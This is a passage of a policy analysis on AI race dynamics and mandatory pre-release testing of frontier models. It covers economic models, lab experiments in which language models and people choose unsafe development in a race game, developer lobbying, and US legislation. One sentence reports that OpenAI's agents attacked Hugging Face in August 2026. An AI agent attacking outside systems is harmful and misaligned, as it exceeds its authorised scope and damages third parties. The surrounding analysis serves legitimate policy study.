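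In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64. When two firms compete, both release at 0.38, when their models have reached only 32% of their maximum quality instead of 93%.

| Policy | Release time | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
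| Binding commitment by both firms | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

The tax makes firms pay for the harm they cause, but they are still tempted to release early because the first to release gets most of the market. A minimum standard removes that temptation by prohibiting early release. Binding commitments work almost as well, but if firms can break their commitments, both do so and release at 0.38.

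The figure of 0.38 does not follow from the paper's payoffs. If both firms released at 0.38, they would split the market and earn about 0.15 each. A firm that waited until 2.40 would get only 30% of the market, but it would sell a much better model and earn about 0.21. One firm should therefore release early and the other late, which makes the outcome without any policy less harmful than the table suggests. The minimum standard is still better than no policy.

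Qi's most surprising claim is that a mandatory waiting period makes released models worse. Developers must stop improving a model when they submit it for review, and Qi argues that they would submit earlier to make up for the wait. This does not follow either. A wait that applies to both firms reduces every payoff by the same proportion, so it does not change whether a firm does better by submitting early or late. Both firms would submit the same models as before and release them later. The argument is stronger when a rival does not have to wait, because a firm that must match that rival's launch date has to stop improving its model sooner.

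A mandate that requires models to pass a test works like Qi's minimum standard, if regulators can define what counts as passing. An information-only mandate with a 30-day review only delays releases. Qi points out that the first kind of mandate can turn into the second. This may happen when regulators cannot specify the standard precisely, as with the EU's delayed technical standards.

### Pausing near a safety threshold

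Neither Han's safe developers nor Qi's firms can respond to a rival before it has gained a lasting advantage. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change how fast they develop capability at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls as its rival's grows.

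If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety progress, each earns less from its own capability but loses less to its rival's. A firm that slows alone bears the first loss without the second effect. In one of the paper's examples, slowing together costs each firm 0.5 in profit growth and slowing alone costs 1. Firms compare these costs with the *effective hazard*, which summarises the risk they would run by racing from the threshold:

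- Below 0.5, racing is stable, and permanent restraint from a tie at the threshold is not.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above 1, restraint is stable, and racing at full speed in every situation is not.

At a hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 if both hold back and 0.345 if both race. But a firm cannot get the 0.40 by slowing down unless its rival slows too. In another calculation with the same values, the rival never slows, and a leader that slows to the pace of safety progress until the rival catches up, then races again, gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced throughout.

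In this model, a firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. When the firms are tied and only a little above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because waiting would take too long and the risk would continue in the meantime. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before capabilities have moved far ahead of safety methods.

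Firms in this model can sustain restraint whenever both prefer it to racing, because rivals respond at once. The prisoner's dilemma returns if a firm can hide its progress until deployment. With the same numbers and a constant risk of 0.9 above the threshold, restraint is worth 0.40. A secret sprint is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, but almost 0.417 if the rival takes very long to notice, so a firm gains by cheating when detection is slow enough.

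Fudenberg and Koh do not model a mandate, but they suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by revealing progress inside a company. Testing a finished model would help less, because the developer may have been sprinting for months before submitting it. The firms also hold back only when doing so protects their own profits. Below a hazard of 0.5, both prefer to race, even if racing leaves the public much worse off.

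### A prize and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of the race comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring danger to others. In Gan's model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period" in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and one that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins it 55% of the time.

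Gan compares the smallest cut in risk that would make one more month of delay worthwhile for the industry as a whole and for a single company. The industry needs a cut of 0.25% per month of delay to offset the cost of receiving profits later. A single company bears only a third of the danger it creates, so it needs a cut of 0.75%. Falling behind its competitors adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%. A company therefore rejects many delays that all three companies would accept if they acted together.

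In the main scenario, the race lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. A rule limiting research at every company would extend the race to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow a little too, and the probability would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve.

Gan concludes that the White House accord of September would not slow this race, because it leaves each company free to choose its own pace. Its audits might lead companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would offset part of the gain by putting 75% of their computing into research instead of 50%. With the same safety work under a common rule, the probability would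 be 4%.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to spend half their computing on research. With a starting risk of 25%, a common rule cuts the risk to 3.8%. In the main scenario, the contest explains 91% of the gap if Gan removes the contest first, but 39% if he first makes each company count all the danger it creates.

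If every company had to complete a 30-day test, none would lose its place in this contest, since only differences in arrival dates matter. But the test would do little to reduce the danger, which builds up during research and ends when the takeoff period is complete. To reduce it much, a test would have to make companies do more safety work or slow down during research.

### A mandate in each of the four models

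| Model | What firms choose | Why they race | What a testing mandate would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Safe or unsafe work in each round | An unsafe developer always wins against a safe one | Help both firms if it forces them to be safe and the risk is high enough |
| Qi | A release date | The first to release gets most of the market | Help if models must pass; a wait alone only postpones release |
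| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed of development | Each firm profits from its lead | Help if it reveals hidden progress early |
| Gan | Share of computing spent on research | The winner takes a prize, and others bear most of the danger | Do little unless it slows research or increases safety work |

The mandates now before Congress fit Qi's model best, because they would act mainly at the point of release. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger arises earlier, inside the company. If those models are right, a release test could be strictly enforced and still leave most of the race unaffected. A test before release catches the danger in time if it comes mainly from customers misusing a released model.

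### Does adding competitors make the race worse?

In the network models of adoption, each additional firm that tests makes testing more attractive to the rest. Most race models give the opposite result. Bova and colleagues restate a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, in which each firm trades speed for safety. The leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second-placed firm. With more firms, the gap between the top two is usually smaller, so the leader can give up less speed for safety. In one version, where the firms know each other's abilities and consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster is 67% with two firms and 83% with five.

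Qi also finds that firms release earlier when they have more competitors. According to the paper's formula, adding a third firm to the numerical example would move the release date from 0.38 to about 0.17, because the first firm to release keeps 70% of the market however many rivals it has, while the others share the remaining 30%. An entrant that took customers mainly from the first firm would weaken this effect.

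Gan's results depend on how the number of companies affects the danger. If the total danger at a given pace stays the same as companies join, each one feels responsible for a smaller share, and research takes 11% of computing with two companies, 50% with three and 95% with four. If each new company instead adds its own danger, competitive pressure is strongest with three companies and weakens after that. Individual companies may then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

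In these models, then, total risk rises with competition, but they differ on whether *each* firm becomes more reckless. Qi concludes that a more concentrated industry would be safer, while acknowledging that weaker competition also has drawbacks. A testing mandate that binds every firm is another way to reduce the pressure to release first, because it removes the advantage of skipping the test without removing any competitors.

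### Developers outside the mandate

A national mandate cannot bind every firm. A country can forbid a foreign company from selling an untested model to the country's residents, but not to customers elsewhere. Qi notes that firms can respond to European rules by releasing earlier in places without them. A mandate is even harder to enforce for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Once someone has published such a model abroad, a regulator can no longer delay its release.

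In the two-developer game, with an adjustment cost of 9, a mandate leaves each firm 1 better off than if neither tested. With a cost of 5, each is 5 better off. If untested foreign rivals took business worth more than this gain from each firm, both would prefer no mandate. The objection is therefore strongest when testing is expensive and customers switch easily.

A country that leads its foreign rivals can delay release somewhat without losing its lead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an outside rival as a deadline under which no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. With this limit in the three-company model, the best common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%, about two-fifths of the reduction possible without a deadline. A 30-day test would use up one of those 12 months. If the foreign rival were only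 a few weeks behind, the same test could eliminate the country's lead.

This deadline represents the foreign developer only crudely, because that developer makes no choices of its own. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a leading country would sometimes gain by slowing down even if its rival never did, because a disaster would hurt both. This would require that the risk be high and that the leader be setting the pace, since a country that is behind does not reduce the danger by waiting.

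Foreign developers may also face rules at home. Qi describes Chinese requirements, in force since August 2023, that generative AI services pass a security assessment before launch. Two countries with separate tests could still race each other if the tests covered different dangers, but neither could claim that the other's developers faced no delay.

Open-weight releases can either slow the race or speed it up. Gan shows that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But actual releases come late, leave much research private and also reach foreign rivals. Qi finds that a trailing firm may publish its model to weaken the leader's advantage, and that the leader then rushes to release first.

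### Races in the laboratory

None of these models can show how people behave in such a race. Domingos and Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited participants online and paired them. In each round, both players saw each other's last choice and progress, then simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) describe the payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse* and put language models through the same race. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earns more in every round, 2.4 rather than 1.0 if the rival chooses safely and 2.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival doesn't. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end wins 100, or the two share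 it if they are level.

The winner, but not the loser, may then lose everything. The probability is the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe.

An evolutionary model predicted that 98% of choices would be unsafe when the maximum risk was 60%, and 2% when it was 90%. The experiment's preregistered comparison found no clear difference between these groups. Players' later choices were instead associated with their rival's previous choice, their own first choice and falling behind. These associations are weaker evidence because they come from exploratory analysis.

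The maximum risk may have mattered so little because even a small lead wins the whole prize. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 each. A player who makes a single unsafe choice against a safe rival finishes half a step ahead and takes everything. Even at the highest maximum risk, that player has only a 10% chance of losing it all and can expect about 99. A small lead is probably worth more in this game than in a market where customers can choose between several good models.

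Pham and colleagues compared the complete records of 340 human players with 60 records from each of seven language models. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People varied widely around their average. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into 11 patterns. All 11 occurred among people, but most of the language models showed only a few.

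In races among three to five language models, the rate of unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But when the instructions described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it made them more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

Such models may also not understand the game well. When Pham and colleagues questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not run the full test on the other models, and they call their findings exploratory.

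The human experiment suggests that people take more risks when a rival does so or pulls ahead. If executives behave the same way, a mandate that delays only some developers could make those developers more reckless. But the participants were individuals playing for a short time, without the lawyers, customers or regulators that a company has to consider. The game also had no test and no way to enforce a promise. The experiment cannot show which game frontier developers are in, because the researchers set the payoffs.

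### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge and other conduct

The behaviour of real developers is more relevant but harder to interpret. Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing dangerous capabilities. The revision removed a commitment to pause training or delay deployment when the company's safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

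The change left room for some pauses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with such a lead resembles the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can wait while it is ahead.

Anthropic's decision to abandon its solo pledge is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, so it does not directly confirm, as Qi claims, that competition defeats restraint. A firm that adopts alone loses in either game, but in a coordination game it would prefer to adopt if its rivals did. Distinguishing the two would require seeing what Anthropic does when its rivals are also bound.

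The models also do not fully support Kaplan's reason. In Gan's scenario, restraint by one of three companies cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, a large benefit to everyone else. That company bears the cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it may be unwilling to stop alone even though stopping would help.

Other events are just as ambiguous. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all released new models between 12 and 24 November 2025, which Qi reads as firms rushing to avoid coming second. The next month, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI and moved resources to speed up its response. These events show that developers watch each other closely, but not that they skipped tests they would otherwise have done. The firms might also have released models together because they trained them on similar schedules.

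OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra points in the other direction. A firm acting alone can evidently be better off holding back a model that it knows has a serious enough fault. Such cases do not need a mandate, provided that the developer itself finds the fault.

In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its development of new capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman and other leaders soon supported him. A firm that would slow down with the others has reason to say so, but a firm that would use the time to get ahead has reason to say the same thing. A developer would give stronger evidence of its intentions by accepting a rule with penalties that applied to itself as well as its rivals.

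## Why some incumbents support mandatory testing and others resist it

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all proposed outside testing of frontier models that would be, or could later become, compulsory. Meta has argued against delaying releases, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has lobbied against a national AI regulator. All four have large data centres and have released models, so past investment does not explain why they disagree. A mandate's value to a developer depends on which rivals the mandate binds, how the developer releases its models and how much the developer trusts the reviewer.

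### Three reasons to want a mandate

A mandate binds rivals that would otherwise skip the test, which matters most to a developer that already tests. In the two-developer game, a firm that tests alone gets a payoff of −3 − *k*, where *k* is the adjustment cost. A law that makes its rival test too raises this to 10 − *k*. The firm gains 13 from the law whatever its adjustment cost, because it already pays that cost. The rival's payoff goes from 2 to 10 − *k*, so it gains only if *k* is below 8.

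A mandate can also burden smaller rivals more than the incumbent. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost.

Suppose tests and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 5% for one with sales of $100 million. If the small developers raise their prices by 5% to cover the cost, and the large one does the same without losing customers, it earns another $500 million a year after spending only $5 million. It would earn much less if customers cut back, or if the small developers had too few customers to influence the price. A 30-day wait before release gives the large developer no such advantage, because it takes up 8% of the year for both.

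Finally, a developer may support a mandate to prevent stricter regulation. Suppose a stricter regime would cost it ten times as much as a federal testing law. If passing the testing law would rule out the stricter regime, the developer should support the law whenever it thinks the chance of the stricter regime is otherwise above 10%.

Developers have reason to take that chance seriously. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, Broadband Breakfast reports. In Congress, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The executive branch has also improvised, intervening twice last summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos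 and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

A developer's reason for supporting mandatory testing should affect what it asks for. A developer that wants to bind its rivals should ask for strong enforcement, while one that wants to raise their costs should oppose exemptions for small firms. A developer worried about a worse regime should ask Congress to override state laws and limit what officials can do. But a company's requests cannot prove its motive. Executives who sincerely fear a catastrophe might ask for the same things, and any company can support exemptions for small firms to avoid looking self-interested.

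### Three reasons to resist one

A developer with a lead may lose it during the review if some rivals, such as foreign companies, do not have to wait. A capability threshold can create this problem even among domestic rivals, because the leader's model crosses the threshold first and must be reviewed, while a slightly weaker competitor launches at once.

The standard might also forbid the way some developers release models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model after an examiner finds a fault. A company that publishes the model's weights can do neither once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards. If the standard requires safeguards that a determined user cannot remove, a model might pass when hosted but fail when its weights are open. The open-weight developer would then have to stop publishing weights, which could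 cost far more than a month's delay.

A developer may support testing but oppose giving the reviewer a veto, because it fears the reviewer could be slow, mistaken or politically biased. In the earlier illustration of a model worth $10 billion a year, a 30-day wait postponed $0.8 billion of revenue. A one-in-five chance that the reviewer would wrongly hold the model for another six months would postpone a further $1 billion on average.

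### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI propose

Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an approach like that of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises US brokerage firms under federal oversight and is funded by those firms. OpenAI wants Congress to write mandatory national rules.

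| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would test** | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | An industry-funded standards body working with federal agencies | CAISI and independent assessors |
| **Power to block a release** | Yes, for four kinds of catastrophic risk | None at first; later, models would have to pass to enter the US market | None in its June blueprint |
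| **Developers covered** | Those above 10²⁵ operations that also have large AI revenues or research budgets | Any whose model reaches set benchmark scores | A "handful" of well-resourced laboratories |
| **State laws** | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework | Not discussed | States should keep legislating until Congress acts |

#### Anthropic

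In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. He conceded that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 a law could easily have missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported only transparency rules. He now considers the risks clear enough to justify binding rules.

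Anthropic's proposal fits the first reason best. Four months after withdrawing its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, the company asked for a law that would bind them as well, with fines that rise with a company's global revenue. The proposal fits poorly with the idea that incumbents support testing to raise their rivals' costs, because it exempts small developers.

In October Anthropic drafted a bill with a much narrower blocking power. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a Politico report, says the government could act only against an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could halt the model. This is closer to an emergency power than to aircraft certification, where the manufacturer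 must show that its product is safe.

Anthropic says the draft represents the framework it published in June. That framework already included safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and Amodei had warned of political favouritism. By October the company had also experienced such powers, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. The narrower wording is consistent with distrust of the reviewer, but Anthropic may also have chosen it to win votes.

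#### Google DeepMind

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, describes developers as being in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. Under his plan, they would at first voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, all models, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The plan's standards body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

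In its final form, the plan would bind a wider range of rivals than most of the bills in Congress. It would begin as a voluntary scheme, however, and Hassabis sets no date for making it mandatory. The leading companies would help design the first tests and probably provide most of the money. This would give them the early influence over a standard that Farrell and Klemperer warn about. But Hassabis wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and he expects the body to develop its own secret tests later.

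#### OpenAI

OpenAI's position changed over the summer. In June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed that CAISI evaluate models but have no power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that the blueprint gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the tests, thresholds and assessors. One would expect this emphasis from a company that mainly wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

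In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) described the request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer less regulation. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, then set out the company's case for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He also endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to back. He calls the approach "reverse federalism," in which states converge on similar rules that Congress later turns into national law.

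OpenAI's endorsement of four more state bills suggests that escaping state regulation was not its only aim. But it also faced public anger over the attack and could expect new rules whether or not it supported them, so supporting them gave it a chance to influence their content. Lehane does not mention a government power to block releases, but Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

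### Meta and xAI

Meta's position fits the concerns about open weights and about the reviewer. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that limiting what individuals can do with AI concentrates power, and that widely available models help defenders find and repair security flaws. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. A standard requiring safeguards that cannot be removed could prevent such releases.

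Zuckerberg proposes a form of government review in which developers share *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model from partway through training, so that officials can look for dangers before the model is finished. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, presents his recommendations as an alternative to screening models for up to a month. The checkpoint review would overlap with development, so it would delay the launch very little. But a checkpoint can lack abilities and safeguards that the finished model has, and Zuckerberg does not make release depend on what officials find. Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria and check whether releases met them.

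Meta's conduct has been consistent with the essay. In June it was the last major US developer that had not agreed to federal review of its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national regulator in a call to President Trump, according to a Politico report cited in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The White House was considering two industry-run options, a body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, so Zuckerberg's objection extended beyond review by government officials.

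The position of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, is harder to interpret. In May he helped persuade the White House to drop a voluntary testing order, but in July he publicly praised Hassabis's proposal. He may prefer an industry body to a government one, or he may have changed his mind after the government began restricting models without an agreed procedure. His praise also doesn't commit him to anything.

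### Would a mandate protect the incumbents?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in September of "regulatory moats", rules that keep competitors out.

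The best-known evidence for this concern comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors of services such as advertising and visitor statistics more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, and market concentration rose by 17%.

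Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. With shares of 50, 30 and 20, the index is 3,800. If the shares became 59, 29 and 12, it would be 4,466, an increase of about 17%. In the study, vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase in concentration, gaining share in a market that had shrunk.

Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, when the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels. The change persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. The study therefore better supports the prediction that concentration rises suddenly when a rule takes effect, and lasts where enforcement is strict, than the prediction that any regulation permanently protects large firms. The study also followed websites for only a few months,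 and other events in 2018 may have affected their choices.

Supporters of testing reply that small developers would be exempt, whereas the GDPR applies to firms of every size. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its framework, limits the rules to developers that meet the computing threshold and have more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A developer with sales of $100 million and a modest research budget would pay nothing. The law would then raise the incumbent's costs but not those of its small rivals, the opposite of what Salop and Scheffman describe.

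The reply is weaker for well-funded challengers. A young company that spends $1.5 billion on research and earns $20 million would escape the FRONTIER Act's duties for "large" developers, because the bill requires both high spending and high revenue. Anthropic's rules would cover that company because they require only one of the two. Hassabis's plan has no financial threshold, so a small company that built a frontier model cheaply would have to take the same tests as Google.

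Even if the law exempts small developers from testing, customers may still prefer tested models. After the GDPR, websites probably kept the largest vendors partly because those vendors seemed safer to work with under the new law. Banks and hospitals might likewise choose a model that has passed the test over an exempt one. A small developer would then need to pass the test to win their business, even though the law did not require it. Affordable voluntary testing might help that developer more than the exemption.

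Companies can also influence what the tests cover. Bogen and colleagues point out that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. This would favour incumbents if their models rarely failed the chosen tests but often caused the omitted harms, and exempting small developers from the law would not change that.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

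The companies' disagreement affected the only federal testing scheme adopted in 2026. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have given the government early access to frontier models. Semafor reports that OpenAI supported it and that Musk, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, persuaded the White House to call it off. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three spoke to Trump between the evening of 20 May and the next morning. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

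Twelve days later Trump signed almost the same text. The main change, according to the commentator Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, was that the government would get a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. For the model worth $10 billion a year, a 90-day wait would have postponed $2.5 billion of revenue instead of $0.8 billion. It would also have been almost twice as long as the 49 days that the median leading model stays in the lead.

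The May draft of the order had already ruled out mandatory licensing. The order is therefore a poor example of the pattern Constantin sees, in which Washington proposes binding reviews and makes them voluntary after hearing from industry. Opponents got the review shortened but could not stop the order. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who opposed the order, called the outcome a fairly major win for officials concerned about safety.

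Zvi expects developers of relevant models to take part regardless of the order's terms, since the government has many ways to punish a company that refuses. Meta's resistance in June suggests that this pressure did not work immediately.

### The case against review before release

Sacks bases his objection on competition with China. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he puts the American lead at six to nine months and says the US could lose it by creating an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI. "Every month counts", he argues. By his figures, a 30-day wait would use up 11% to 17% of the lead.

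The comparison with the FDA overstates the danger of a 30-day review. According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, longer than any plausible lead in AI. A fixed 30-day review also sets the release schedule back only once, and developers can continue research during the review. Sacks's argument is much stronger against open-ended reviews or a 60-day review followed by months of repairs.

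Ball objects to the choice of reviewer, asking what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. The order keeps the threshold for review classified, so most researchers at an AI company cannot know whether the review applies to the model they are training. He also thinks the order creates the machinery for a licensing system, which supporters of a mandate could see as an advantage.

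Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, welcomed the shorter review but noted that officials have no deadline for deciding whether the order covers a model, or for commenting on which partners may receive it afterwards. He thinks they could use these gaps to favour some companies over others. A law could set both deadlines, so his concern is more a reason to draft a mandate carefully than to reject one.

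### The dispute over state laws

A federal law that overrides state rules would give developers something in return for accepting tests. Congress has refused to grant an override without a testing requirement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

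The original FRONTIER Act offered a bargain in which developers would accept audits and states would lose the power to add similar duties. Rep. Trahan's November revision would let states keep stricter laws, so developers would gain less from supporting the bill because they might have to pass a federal audit and still face a harder one in California. The revision is more attractive to legislators who do not trust the federal government to enforce its own standard. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed on whether to let states keep stricter laws.

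Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is strong, so it could in principle accept either version. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws eventually, but Lehane adds that common rules need not freeze state requirements. Companies that support testing mainly to avoid a patchwork of state laws have more reason to stop supporting the revised bill.

### Votes in the new Congress

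The election of 3 November improved the prospects for a mandate. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result does not show how many voters wanted safety tests. Some were probably thinking about electricity and land, since voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast.

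Legislators in both parties support new AI rules. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus. But legislators favour different measures, from incident reporting to a ban on superintelligence. Sen. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing models. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

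Under the Senate's usual rules, a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, assuming no Democrat voted against the bill.

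Trump's public position suggests he might veto the bill. Truthout quotes posts in which he calls the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax and says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. But he signed the June order after first rejecting it. He also wants a single national standard, which Congress could offer him in exchange for accepting mandatory testing. Trahan's revision would remove much of that offer, though it made the bill easier for many Democrats to support.

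## Phase-in periods, exemptions for existing models and review deadlines

Legislators who lack the votes for an immediate mandate can make its timing easier on incumbents. They can delay the start of its duties, exempt models already on sale, limit how long a review may take, or hold off until AI can do much of the compliance work. These options lower different parts of the adjustment cost, but all of them give developers some reason to act in ways that weaken the mandate.

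| Tool | Cost it mainly lowers | Behaviour it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-in period | Changing procedures and safeguards in a hurry | Waiting, in the hope that legislators postpone the date |
| Grandfathering | Repairing and retesting existing models | Releasing models early to beat the cut-off, and keeping old ones in use |
| Review deadline | Delay | Leaving the examiner too little time or money to finish |
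| Automation trigger | Tests, paperwork and staff time | Holding back the tools that would start the duty |

### Oil tankers and the age of the ship

A *phase-in* delays a duty so that firms can comply when they would be replacing their equipment anyway. International rules on oil tankers worked this way.

An empty tanker needs water in its hull to stay stable. Older tankers pumped sea water into the tanks that had held oil, then pumped the oily water out before loading the next cargo. Segregated ballast tanks hold only water, which prevents the mixing but leaves less room for cargo. Under MARPOL, the main international treaty on pollution from ships, large tankers delivered after June 1982 had to have these tanks. Owners of existing crude-oil tankers had the cheaper alternative of washing their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water.

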